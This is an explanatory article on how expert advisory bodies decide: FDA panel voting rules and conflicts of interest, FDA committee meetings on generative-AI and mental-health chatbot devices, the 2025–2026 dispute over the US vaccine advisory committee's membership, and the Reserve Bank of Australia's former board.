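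## FDA advisory committees: voting order, conflicts of interest and AI devices

OpenAI's board had one leading scientist among its six members. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs and medical devices may be sold, has advisory committees made up almost entirely of experts, but their members still have to rely on one another. The committees meet in public, so researchers can read what the members said, see how they voted and learn years later which of the drugs they recommended did harm.

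### Who sits on a panel and what it hears

The FDA decides many applications on its own and calls a panel for the hard cases, for example when trial results conflict or when the evidence is weak but patients have no other treatment. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, describes how the panels work. Most members are doctors or researchers in fields such as clinical medicine, biostatistics and engineering, and a few represent patients or consumers. Standing members serve for several years, and the FDA often adds temporary members who know the disease or type of product.

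Each of these experts is a layperson outside her own specialty. A cardiologist can tell whether a change in heart rhythm is dangerous, but she may have to trust the biostatistician about whether the trial was large enough to detect it.

Before the meeting, the manufacturer and the FDA's staff each prepare briefing papers. At the meeting, which usually lasts a day, both sides present and answer questions. The members then discuss and vote on questions that the FDA has written, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Hearing from two sides with different interests protects members somewhat from depending on a single source, but both sides draw on the same clinical trials, so neither can report a side effect that the trials were too short to show.

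Members can at least notice such a gap. When a panel reviewed the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device, some members objected that the trials had followed patients for only two years. Complications often appeared after about ten years, and nearly 40% of patients chose to have the band removed.

The panels only advise, but the FDA usually does what they recommend. According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, it follows 81.8% of majority recommendations and 97.4% of unanimous ones. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, cite a government database in which the agency fully follows 84% of recommendations and partly follows another 10%. These figures don't measure the panels' influence, because the FDA's staff study the same evidence and might have reached the same conclusion on their own. The agency sometimes overrides a panel, as it did when it approved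 the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite the panel's clear opposition.

The FDA departs from about 18% of majority recommendations and under 3% of unanimous ones. If it treats unanimity as a sign of stronger evidence, it needs to know whether committee members reached their views independently.

### The change of voting rule in 2007

Until 1 August 2007, panels voted sequentially. The chair picked a member, who announced a vote and explained it, and then the next member did the same. Members now vote simultaneously by pressing electronic buttons, and they reveal and explain their votes only after the tally. The FDA made the change to stop herding and cited economists' models of it.

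The switch is a natural experiment, a change that researchers can study although nobody designed it for research. The panels did not choose when to switch, so the comparison is not simply between cautious panels and bold ones. The *Management Science* researchers collected transcripts and minutes of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, at which panels voted on 1,091 questions about particular drugs or devices. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the switch and 26% after it. Part of that drop reflects other differences between the periods, such as the kind of product and the make-up of the panel. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that the share of unanimous votes fell from 44.5% to 32.1%.

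They also found that the discussions before the vote had changed. They measured this with software that represents each word as a point in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. A panel that covers many subjects produces a larger cloud of points than one that sticks to a single subject. After the switch, the spread along each dimension grew by about 3.3% on average. The measure is crude because a digression enlarges the cloud as much as an important fact does.

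Other changes are easier to interpret. Under simultaneous voting, the share of questions that members addressed by name to another voting member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Speaking time became more equal, as did the confidence that members' language conveyed. The researchers argue that a member who expects to hear others vote can sit through the discussion and learn their opinions later without asking. When everyone votes at once, she has to ask before the vote, and her questions can bring out information that others had not shared.

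In the researchers' statistical model, the broader discussion accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. Discussion was also broader on panels whose members came from more professions and had sat together more often. There is weaker evidence that consumer representatives, whom a panel might regard as laypeople, also broadened discussion.

### Whether the recommendations improved

The researchers then followed 215 new drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted how many later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, and how many received a new or stronger boxed warning, the most serious safety warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

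| Later event | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting | Significant in the adjusted analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) | No |
| First boxed warning, for drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | Yes |
| Stronger boxed warning, for drugs that already had one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) | No |

All three rates fell, and not simply because the panels had become stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it. But drugs approved earlier had been on the market longer, so there was more time for problems to emerge. In the analysis that adjusts for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings is statistically significant. The estimate for stronger warnings suggests an increase, though it is very imprecise.

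The size of the one significant result is hard to believe. The model estimates that the rate of first boxed warnings was about 94% lower under simultaneous voting than before. But there were only 20 warnings, and the model adjusts for more than a dozen other factors. With so few events, such a model can easily overestimate an effect. A later warning is also an imperfect sign that a panel made a mistake, because some side effects are too rare for any trial to reveal. Nobody can count the drugs that panels wrongly rejected, since those drugs seldom reach the market.

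The greatest weakness is that every panel switched at once, so no group kept the old rule. Anything else that changed around 2007 could have contributed, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. The researchers tried to rule out other causes by looking only at the three years on either side of the switch, by comparing meetings with the same chair, and by comparing panels on which at least three-quarters of the members had served both before and after. The results on voting and discussion held up. Simultaneous voting therefore likely reduced unanimity and fairly likely improved discussion, but the evidence that it made drugs safer is suggestive at best.

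### How much of the agreement was copying

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the same switch to estimate how often members had copied each other. They built a model of how a member combines her own assessment with the votes she has already heard, and fitted it to votes on new drugs. About half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but members did so in only 9% of sequential votes.

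The two figures are compatible because a member who is willing to copy often doesn't. The first voter has nobody to follow, and later voters often agree with the earlier ones anyway. Even so, on a panel of twelve, 9% comes to about one vote per question, and one copied vote can turn an 11–1 vote into a unanimous one. The recommendation stays the same, but the FDA no longer sees that one member had doubts.

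Temporary members were more prone to herding than standing members. The FDA often recruits temporary members for their knowledge of a particular field, so sequential voting may have suppressed some of the expert opinions the agency most wanted.

The *Management Science* researchers argue that better discussion mattered more than the end of herding, because the voting rule had no statistically significant effect on unanimity after they controlled for the breadth of discussion. But their estimate of the remaining effect is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as the whole original effect. Their result is therefore consistent with the amount of herding that Newham and Midjord estimate, and both mechanisms may have contributed.

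Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the FDA's panel on circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005, where seating determined speaking order. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether voting was simultaneous or sequential. If members were simply herding, later speakers would be more likely to join the majority. However, the study excluded unanimous votes, in which any herding would have been complete. One possible explanation for the pattern is that early speakers set the terms of the discussion, and members with other concerns speak too late to persuade anyone. A chair could easily vary the speaking order, or ask members to write down their initial views before anyone speaks.

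The study also implies that at least one panel sometimes voted simultaneously before 2007. If others did too, the before-and-after comparison probably understates the effect of the new rule.

Canen and Iaryczower offer separate evidence that discussion is useful. They modelled panel meetings from 2007 to 2020, assuming that members question the presenters until they have heard enough to vote. In simulations, cutting the time for discussion usually made recommendations much less accurate. Their model assumes that members have no private information and learn only from the presenters' answers, whereas the *Management Science* researchers think that members learn from each other. Both could be true, and either way a panel that only read the briefing papers would do worse.

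Their estimates also show why expertise alone doesn't guarantee a good recommendation. Seven of the fifteen committees had a better than 80% chance of eventually giving the correct recommendation, while four had a chance below 50%. Those four were very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poor at the other. Almost all of their shortfall came from how members weighed the two kinds of error, not from the quality of their information. "Correct" here means correct according to the model, which is a weaker test than patients' later outcomes. But if the estimates are roughly right, replacing those members with better scientists who had the same priorities would not have helped much.

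### Members with ties to industry

Strict recusal can exclude panel members who know a product because they have worked with its maker or a competitor. US law lets the FDA waive its conflict-of-interest rules when its need for a person's services outweighs the conflict, but over the years the agency has limited the waivers it grants.

If members with ties to industry vote for approval more often, they may be favouring a sponsor, they may understand the product better than their colleagues do, or both. A simple comparison of votes cannot distinguish these explanations.

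*Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) uses a model to estimate each committee member's skill separately from any bias connected with ties to the sponsor or its competitors. The researchers gathered members' degrees, ages, fields and scientific contributions. They looked for financial ties in the disclosures in members' published papers, members' own reports to the FDA, and the payments that companies must report under the US Sunshine Act. Roughly, the model treats votes that vary with the quality of the product as a sign of skill, and votes that lean the same way whatever the quality as a sign of bias. Ties to competitors matter because a member who consults for a rival company might lean against approval.

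Canen and Iaryczower describe earlier research on industry ties and voting as mixed. In the *Management Science* study, panels whose members had larger financial conflicts had broader discussions, and the researchers suggest that the FDA accepts a member with a serious conflict only when she has rare knowledge. This finding is a correlation and concerns discussions rather than votes, so it doesn't rule out that members raise useful points and then vote for their sponsor.

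Suppose a panel can seat either a leading specialist who has consulted for the manufacturer or a generalist with no ties. The generalist correctly judges 70% of good products and 70% of bad ones. The specialist recognises 95% of good products, but her tie makes her lenient, and she lets through 20% of bad ones. Her mistakes favour the manufacturer, but she still lets through fewer bad products than the generalist, who lets through 30%. Excluding her would protect patients only if her leniency led her to let through more than 30%.

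This calculation treats her vote as one among many. But a respected specialist can also sway her colleagues during the discussion, so her bias can affect several votes even if members vote simultaneously. A panel can reduce this risk by disclosing her interests and letting her answer questions as a guest without voting. The panel keeps much of her knowledge, although a guest hears less of the members' discussion and has fewer chances to correct their mistakes.

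### The first meeting on generative AI

The FDA used guests in this way in November 2024, at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. The committee discussed medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content, such as the text of a draft X-ray report. The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) record that the agency issued no conflict-of-interest waivers. Two of the guest speakers who explained how to evaluate such systems had disclosed interests in companies, though the FDA described the companies as unaffected by the meeting.

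The FDA transcript *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) lists fifteen people on the committee. The chair, Ami Bhatt, is a cardiologist. The four other voting members were a psychologist, a second cardiologist, a physician who worked as a health executive, and Laura Stanley, a computing professor who runs a laboratory on human interaction. One person represented industry and another represented consumers. The remaining eight were temporary members without a vote, including strong technical members such as Pratik Shah, who gave generative AI as his field, and Peter Elkin, who does AI research. Their lack of a vote made no difference on the day, because the FDA asked for discussion and the committee did not vote on anything.

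The FDA asked broad questions about what manufacturers should tell it before a device goes on sale, how to control the risks and how to monitor devices in use. Many such devices rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that usually comes from another company.

Some of the difficulty was with basic terms. Early on, Thomas Radman, of the National Institutes of Health, asked whether a generative model has to keep learning after its release. It does not, because a manufacturer can lock it. The cardiologist Thomas Maddox then proposed asking whether a device was "dynamic", and Bhatt added the word to her summary. Much later, an FDA official asked what "dynamic" meant, and Maddox agreed that "adaptive" was more precise.

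Several members wanted manufacturers to describe their models' training data, but Radman pointed out that the companies behind the largest foundation models do not disclose it. Shah suggested asking manufacturers whether the underlying model was trained on examples of the condition the device is meant to detect. A manufacturer that buys access to another company's model may be unable to answer, and the committee found no solution to this. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) advises providing such information "to the extent possible".

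The members depended most on one person, Shah, when the FDA asked which performance measures suit generative AI. Its examples included perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text, and the Structural Similarity Index, which measures how closely two images match. Radman replied mainly about labelling and whether a device gives consistent answers, and the consumer representative returned to an earlier question. Shah was the first to discuss the measures themselves. He recommended checking generated images by computer, then asking whether a clinician would accept them, and then working out how to explain the results to people. He also warned that a map of the parts of an image that activated a model may not show why the model reached its decision.

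Apurv Soni, a physician, replied that the FDA should keep familiar measures such as sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test detects), because measures that only specialists understand cause problems of their own. Maddox asked whether Shah's second step would mean regulating how doctors practise, which the FDA does not do. Nobody questioned the technical part of Shah's answer or discussed perplexity. Bhatt then gave the FDA Shah's three steps, in the same order, as the committee's view, although they were one person's opinion. This was deference in the strict sense, and it was probably sound, since Shah had worked on the problem and had no evident stake in the answer.

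The written summary released after the meeting omits most of that opinion. It mentions sensitivity, unusual cases and changes in performance over time, but not the computer checks on images, which were the most specific technical advice on that question.

Deference was riskier when Elkin said that experts normally recommend training a model for three to five epochs (passes through the data) and that developers who used 20 or 100 were overtraining. Three to five is a reasonable rule of thumb for adapting a language model to a new task, but developers often train image models for a hundred epochs or more without harm. No member objected, and Bhatt included the number of epochs in her spoken summary. A second specialist in training models could easily have corrected the point.

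The members without technical knowledge of AI contributed most in their own areas of expertise. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, asked how patients at home would judge the authority of a chatbot that knew their name and history. Jessica Jackson, the psychologist, asked for results broken down by type of patient and clinic. Elkin wanted the committee to consider banning uses the FDA had not approved, but Maddox called it "a fool's errand" to dictate use and doubted that the law allowed it. Craven (2024) reports in *Generative AI* that some members questioned whether the FDA should get involved at all.

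The FDA also asked whether it should require stress tests, in which people deliberately try to make a device fail. The committee could have voted on this, though a vote would have been awkward on a question as open as which measures to use. Instead, the members answered one after another, each having heard the previous answers, which is how panels voted before 2007. Chevon Rariy, the health executive, said yes, depending on the risk. Elkin called the tests absolutely necessary, Radman wanted an independent body to run them, and the industry representative opposed requiring them for every device. If the *Management Science* researchers are right that an approaching vote gives members a reason to question each other, a meeting without a vote also loses some of that questioning.

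### The meeting on AI therapists

The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI to treat a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The members therefore considered an imaginary product, described in the FDA's discussion questions (2025) as a chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with major depression who refuses ordinary therapy. The agency then made the case progressively harder by supposing that patients would buy the chatbot without a prescription, that it would diagnose depression by itself, that it would treat several conditions related to sadness, and finally that children and adolescents would use it.

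This time the members included psychiatrists such as John Torous and Wayne Goodman, and they could say in detail what a good trial would need. They did not want trials that compared the chatbot only with a waiting list, because almost any attention may look effective compared with no treatment. They wanted to know how often the chatbot missed signs of danger, and whether patients functioned better in daily life as well as scoring better on a questionnaire. They also wanted independent investigators to run the trials, and they would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression.

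The later steps were harder for them. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, describes members as shocked and at times lost for words. When the discussion reached children, Bhatt said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." Nobody had good evidence about how such a chatbot affects children, so more knowledge of machine learning would not have helped much. The panel already included psychiatrists, but most members agreed that specialists in child psychiatry should be central to developing such a chatbot.

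Without that evidence, the members put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Torous proposed that the FDA "assume the worst-case scenario" and require manufacturers to show that each chatbot avoids it. This is close to the veto that an uninformed principal keeps in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The members relied more on the speakers to understand how the models themselves behave. One speaker was Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team had built a therapy chatbot, Therabot, and reported strong results from a randomised trial. When Rariy asked who should check a model as it changes, Jacobson said developers should do the testing and the FDA should audit their process. He may be right, since he knows how quickly the models change, but he was a developer advising on how to supervise developers. Another speaker, Miguel Amador of Complear Health, wanted independent bodies to take part in the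 monitoring.

The committee again did not vote, so the written record matters, and the FDA's two summaries differ in tone. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) says there are "special considerations" for children and lists potential benefits and safeguards. The fuller summary, which the agency signed in late December, reports "strong discomfort" with any unsupervised use by children. An official who read only the first summary would not have learned how worried the members were, whereas a vote on each step would have shown this in numbers.

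By the time of the second meeting, the FDA had drafted guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and was asking the public how to evaluate them after deployment. The committee had discussed both subjects in 2024, but it had also discussed so many others that it is hard to tell whether its advice influenced the FDA. By contrast, when a committee votes against a particular drug, outsiders can compare the vote with the agency's decision.

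### Fewer panels, and a dispute over who sits on them

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that the share of approved drugs that the FDA sent to a panel fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the first digital health meeting, had suggested that panels need not vote at every meeting, but of 30 current and former members whom the federation interviewed in 2024, 87% gave voting the highest possible rating for importance. People tend to value their own votes, but the digital health meetings support the members' view that voting makes a panel's advice clearer.

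Panels still vote on individual products. RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that one committee voted on therapies for a muscle-wasting disease and for melanoma. In 2026 the sharper dispute was about membership. That July a panel considered whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026) had reported in June, in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, that some of the panel's experts promoted peptides. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest the week before the meeting, according to another edition of *This Week at FDA*.

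Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. In a close vote, a few appointments can decide the result, whatever the voting rule. The argument for seating people with conflicts of interest is also weaker here. A specialist who has tested a drug for its maker may know things her colleagues don't, but promoting a treatment that lacks good evidence is a poor sign of such knowledge.

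On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide effort to recruit a wider range of people to its committees. This could bring in specialists the agency has overlooked, including people who understand AI and have no ties to its makers, but the FDA will still choose among the candidates. The agency's leadership has also been unstable, so the recruits may serve under different leaders from those who began the effort. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, reversed some of Makary's policies and then submitted his own resignation, effective 4 December. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report that Sara Brenner, a physician, will replace him as acting commissioner.

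## The US vaccine advisory committee after its members were replaced in 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on how doctors should use vaccines that the FDA has licensed. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 committee members and appointed others. In March 2026, a federal judge blocked 13 of the new appointments, largely because most of the appointees did not seem to be vaccine experts.

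The case is a political fight as well as a test of expertise. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, describes Kennedy as an anti-vaccine activist, and the medical groups that sued him also oppose his vaccine policies. Kennedy chose the new members, so their votes may reflect his aims more than any gaps in their knowledge. This makes it risky to generalise from their votes to other bodies with few technical members.

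### What the committee does and who may join it

ACIP formally only advises the CDC, whose director decides whether to adopt its recommendations. But Congress has tied insurance coverage and vaccine purchases to them. Private insurers must cover recommended vaccines at no cost to patients, Medicaid must cover them too, and the Vaccines for Children programme, which serves mainly poorer and uninsured children, buys from a list the committee draws up. Work groups study the evidence and draft recommendations, then the full committee debates and votes in public.

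In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Murphy (2026) sets out what the committee's charter requires. Members must be authorities who know immunisation practice and public health, have expertise in vaccine use or research, or can assess whether vaccines work and are safe. Choosing them used to take about two years. Candidates submitted letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed them.

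Kennedy announced his first appointees two days after the dismissals. He argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the old committee had persistent conflicts of interest and approved vaccines almost automatically, and that replacing it would restore public trust. Conflicts are a fair concern on any panel with links to industry, but dismissing every member went much further than having those with conflicts recuse themselves. He also removed representatives of medical societies from the work groups, calling the societies special interest groups, and the work groups lost another source of expertise.

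### Which new members knew about vaccines

Twelve members voted at the September 2025 meeting. Murphy later listed nine of them among appointees who appeared to lack vaccine expertise. The table compares his assessment with their votes on two motions. CDC's *September 18-19, 2025 Meeting Summary* gives the September votes by name. Demasi (2025) names the three members who voted no in December. The count was 8–3 and the committee then had eleven members, so the other eight must have voted yes.

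| Member | Field | Vaccine expertise, according to Murphy | Combined vaccine, September | Hepatitis B, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cody Meissner | Paediatrics | Not on his list | No | No |
| Vicky Pebsworth | Nursing | Not on his list | Yes | Yes |
| Martin Kulldorff | Biostatistics | Not assessed | Yes | Had left |
| Retsef Levi | Operations management | Some experience, not enough | Yes | Yes |
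| Robert Malone | Biochemistry | Some experience, not enough | Abstained | Yes |
| Catherine Stein | Epidemiology | Some experience, not enough | Yes | Yes |
| Hilary Blackburn | Pharmacy | No evidence of any | No | Yes |
| Evelyn Griffin | Obstetrics | No evidence of any | Yes | Yes |
| Joseph Hibbeln | Psychiatry | No evidence of any | No | No |
| Kirk Milhoan | Paediatric cardiology | No evidence of any | Yes | Yes |
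| James Pagano | Emergency medicine | No evidence of any | Yes | Yes |
| Raymond Pollak | Transplant surgery | No evidence of any | Yes | No |

Most of the new members were experts in some field, but many were laypeople on vaccines, and their questions and suggestions sometimes reflected that. Milhoan asked how much adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response) was in two measles vaccines, and CDC staff told him that neither contained any. Griffin suggested a placebo trial in families that already refused vaccines. The staff explained that such families differ from others and would have to accept that their child might be randomly assigned the vaccine.

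Credentials are only a rough guide, though. Levi and Pollak both raised a sound objection that doesn't take a career in vaccines to see. The second dose might look safer than it is, because children who reacted badly to the first may never get a second.

### The combined measles vaccine

The September motion was to stop recommending the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox for children under four. The combined vaccine is a single injection, but children can instead have two separate injections at the same visit. In toddlers, the combined vaccine causes 1.3 to 4.3 extra febrile seizures (convulsions caused by fever) per 10,000 first doses, depending on the study. About 85% of toddlers already got the separate injections, which the CDC preferred unless parents wanted the combined vaccine.

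Meissner said that these seizures frighten families but have an excellent prognosis, and that parents should keep the choice. Levi answered that nobody had strong evidence that a second injection deterred parents, so he favoured the option that looked safer. Kulldorff asked whether a seizure made parents less willing to vaccinate afterwards, but the CDC had no data. Jason Goldman, representing the American College of Physicians, wanted the committee's usual structured review, which also covers cost, fairness and practicality.

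The motion passed 8–3. The vote did not simply divide experts from uninformed members. Kulldorff, who voted yes, knew the safety data well enough to correct the manufacturer's representative on who had first detected the seizure risk. Informed people could disagree about the motion because the members were weighing a small, known risk against an unknown effect on vaccination rates.

Members understood the next motion much less well. It would have stopped the Vaccines for Children programme from paying for the combined vaccine before the age of four, to match the vote they had just taken. CDC staff had prepared it late the night before, and Malone complained that members had no written text. Meissner said he was confused about what a "no" would do. The motion failed 1–8 with three abstentions, so the committee had advised against the combined vaccine for children under four while keeping it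 free for poorer children. The next day members reversed themselves, 9–0 with three abstentions. They voted aloud, which allows the herding the FDA tried to stop in 2007.

Kulldorff said that most members were new and might not yet understand some technical issues. Five were at their first meeting, and the other seven had joined in June. The members needed a written motion and more practice with the programme's rules. More knowledge of vaccines would have helped little, since Meissner, who already knew the subject well, was also confused. Replacing members a few at a time would have kept more people who had experience with the rules.

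### The hepatitis B vaccine at birth

Meissner's defeat in December is a clearer case of a technical member being outvoted. The CDC recommended a hepatitis B vaccine within 24 hours of birth for nearly all newborns. In September the committee considered a delay for infants whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. Several members said the data and wording confused them, and the committee voted 11–1 to postpone the decision, according to Advisory Board (2025). *CDC panel votes to trim hepatitis B vaccine guidance* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that confusion over the wording also delayed the December vote by a day.

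In September a CDC scientist had presented the case for the birth dose, saying that about 90% of infants infected at birth develop an incurable chronic infection. In December a contractor, Cynthia Nevison, presented the burden of disease, according to CDC's *December 04-05, 2025 Meeting Summary*. She said that officials had recorded seven chronic infections from birth in 2023, while a CDC model estimated about 601, and she argued that the model's assumptions inflated its estimate. She could be partly right, but official records also miss undiagnosed infections. Members who could not judge the model had to choose whose account to trust.

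The new motion left the decision about the birth dose to parents and their doctors, and advised those who declined it to wait until the child was at least two months old. Manatt's *ACIP Votes to End Universal Hepatitis B Birth Dose Recommendation* reports that Meissner told the committee, "We are doing harm by changing this wording," and predicted more liver cancer and early deaths. Levi said that experts had never tested the vaccines properly, a claim CBS News called false. Stein made a better case for the majority. She argued that for low-risk infants the issue was informed consent, and that insurance would still cover the vaccine, according to Medical Economics.

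Hibbeln objected that the committee had waited three months to discuss the two-month age and had still heard no evidence about it, according to CIDRAP's *CDC advisers drop decades-old universal hepatitis B birth dose recommendation*. The committee also suggested testing children's blood before they finish the series of doses. According to ContagionLive (2025), Hibbeln said no data showed this would work.

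The birth-dose motion passed 8–3. Seven of the eight members who voted for it were on Murphy's list, but so were two of the three who voted against it, Hibbeln and Pollak. Hibbeln did not need to be a vaccine expert to notice that nobody had justified a number in the motion. Some members who voted for it cared most about parents' rights, and vaccine experts with the same priorities might have voted the same way.

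A body can trust its technical member too much, but it can also outvote that member without answering their objections. A rule requiring members to respond to factual objections before voting would have helped here, because Hibbeln's question about the two-month age was factual.

### How the judge measured expertise

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and for the work it has to do. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the other plaintiffs argued that the new committee was not. Murphy started from the committee's function, which is to advise on vaccines. Under a federal regulation, committees that need technical expertise should include people with relevant qualifications and experience. Murphy used the committee's charter to decide what was relevant, then compared the charter with the members' biographies on the committee's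 website.

He found that at most six of the 15 members serving in March 2026 had meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of the six had joined after the groups filed their motion, and he only assumed that they were qualified. At most four of the 13 members whose appointments were in dispute therefore had such experience.

Some of Murphy's judgements were close. Levi had written two papers on COVID vaccines, which Murphy considered relevant but not enough to count as expertise. Murphy wrote that both appeared months before Levi's appointment, but his footnote dates the second to nine days after it. Malone had worked on early mRNA technology in the 1980s and 1990s, which Murphy thought was too long ago. Stein had published 115 papers and studied tuberculosis and other infectious diseases for more than two decades. Murphy saw no evidence that this work concerned vaccines, but another judge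 might have decided that an epidemiologist can assess vaccine safety.

Murphy accepted that further evidence might show more expertise, but the government had given him only the website's summaries. He also relied on how Kennedy had chosen the members. The department had published no call for nominations in the *Federal Register*, and Kennedy had selected the first appointees in less than four months. The ruling was preliminary, so Murphy was deciding who would probably win.

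The medical groups asked Murphy to stop the committee from meeting. The government replied that he should suspend only enough members to restore the balance. Murphy did not want to pick the committee himself, so he suspended all 13 appointments, reasoning that the selection process had tainted the whole group. Those suspended included Meissner, whom other members had outvoted. Murphy also suspended the new committee's votes and a January 2026 memo, issued without consulting the committee, that had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

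### The appeal

In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, the government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), argue that an appointment has no legal effect of its own, because nothing changes until the CDC's director adopts the committee's advice. On this view, the courts cannot review appointments and the medical groups cannot sue over them. The lawyers also warn of "judicial credentialing" of advisers across the government and complain that Murphy never identified the standard he was applying. They do not criticise the former members or defend the expertise of the new ones.

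That last complaint has some merit. Murphy said he had used no mathematical formula, and his opinion does not make clear whether eight qualified members out of fifteen would have been enough. A court can enforce a duty to appoint experts only if it has some way to judge who is an expert and how many a committee needs. A law that required AI experts on a safety board would raise the same questions, such as whether two recent papers are enough to qualify someone and whether work on much older systems still counts as expertise.

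The measure is also weak if the official who appoints the members can change it. In December 2025 the government repealed a rule requiring committees to have a plan for balancing their membership. After Murphy's ruling, the department revised ACIP's charter twice. According to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), the second version leaves Kennedy in full control of who joins.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 6 October 2026, and its judges were more troubled by the remedy. Raymond reports that Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. Barron also found it hard to tell what harm the order was meant to prevent. The groups' lawyer, Andrew Pincus, answered that the order protected public health. The government has not appealed against the suspension of the votes or the January memo,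 so those parts of the order do not depend on the outcome of the appeal. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### What the lack of a quorum has cost

With 13 appointments suspended, ACIP has too few members to act. By the October hearing, it had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The earlier vaccine schedule still applies, but the committee cannot add a new vaccine or update its advice. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quotes a list of open questions from Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director. The questions concern an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak, this season's respiratory vaccines, and whether people over 75 need another vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus. The medical society that publishes IDSA Reporter is among the groups suing Kennedy. Medical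 societies have published their own advice, but insurers' legal duty to pay depends on the federal committee.

The government says the order deters it from appointing anyone new, because the court might block those people too. CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* replies that the order covers only the existing appointees, so Kennedy could appoint qualified members through the normal process. It adds that the government waited 44 days to appeal and another 44 to ask the court to hurry. Murphy did leave Kennedy free to make new appointments, so the government seems responsible for much of the delay. However, the traditional selection process takes two years and would not have filled the seats in time for this winter either. The department is taking nominations until 31 December 2026.

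## Central banks: Australia's part-time board, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve

For decades, a part-time board drawn largely from business set the Reserve Bank of Australia's (RBA) cash rate, the country's main interest rate. Raising it makes borrowing more expensive, which slows inflation but can increase unemployment. In March 2025, three months before Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee, Australia also replaced its board, but to bring in more expertise, and a new Monetary Policy Board now sets the rate.

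Compared with most bodies, central banks have left better records of how experts and non-experts decide together. Their committees answer nearly the same question many times a year. Some publish every member's vote, and the US Federal Reserve also publishes transcripts of its discussions, so researchers can measure things that people on other boards describe only through anecdotes.

### What the old Australian board could challenge

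In 2022 Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked a panel of three to review the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA). Its report, *An RBA fit for the future* (RBA Review, 2023), describes a board of nine: the governor, who chaired it, the deputy governor, the head of the Treasury, and six external members who spent a day or two a month on board work.

The governor and deputy governor began discussing the economy with the bank's staff about two weeks before each meeting. The external members generally did not attend these discussions, and most had no access to staff below assistant governor. They received their papers on a Friday and met the following Tuesday for a little under four hours. The bank's executives wrote the decision paper, which usually recommended a particular choice.

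The board had not voted against such a recommendation in at least ten years, or about 110 decisions at eleven meetings a year. If the board had independently rejected one recommendation in twenty, the chance of it rejecting none in that time would have been only 0.4%. Members may have had more influence than this suggests, because the board decided by broad agreement without recording individual votes, and a governor who knows what members think can avoid proposing what they would refuse. But members described their role modestly. Some said they gave feedback on current business conditions, others that they offered an informed second opinion or a "pub test" of how the public would understand a decision. None of these roles involves checking the forecasts behind the recommendation.

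The board's weakness mattered most during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the bank began using unfamiliar tools. One was a yield target, a commitment to hold the interest rate on certain government bonds near a chosen level. Another was forward guidance, in which the bank told the public how long it expected to keep rates low.

| Date | What happened | The board's part |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | The bank extended the yield target | The bank did not consult it |
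| October 2020 | The governor tied forward guidance to the calendar | Its previous papers had not presented this as a policy decision |
| November 2020 | The bank adopted a programme of bond purchases | It approved the programme without a detailed analysis of costs, benefits and financial risks, and had not asked for one |
| Mid-2021 | Senior staff discussed ending the yield target | Nobody told it about these options |
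| October 2021 | The bank stopped defending the yield target | The bank did not consult it |

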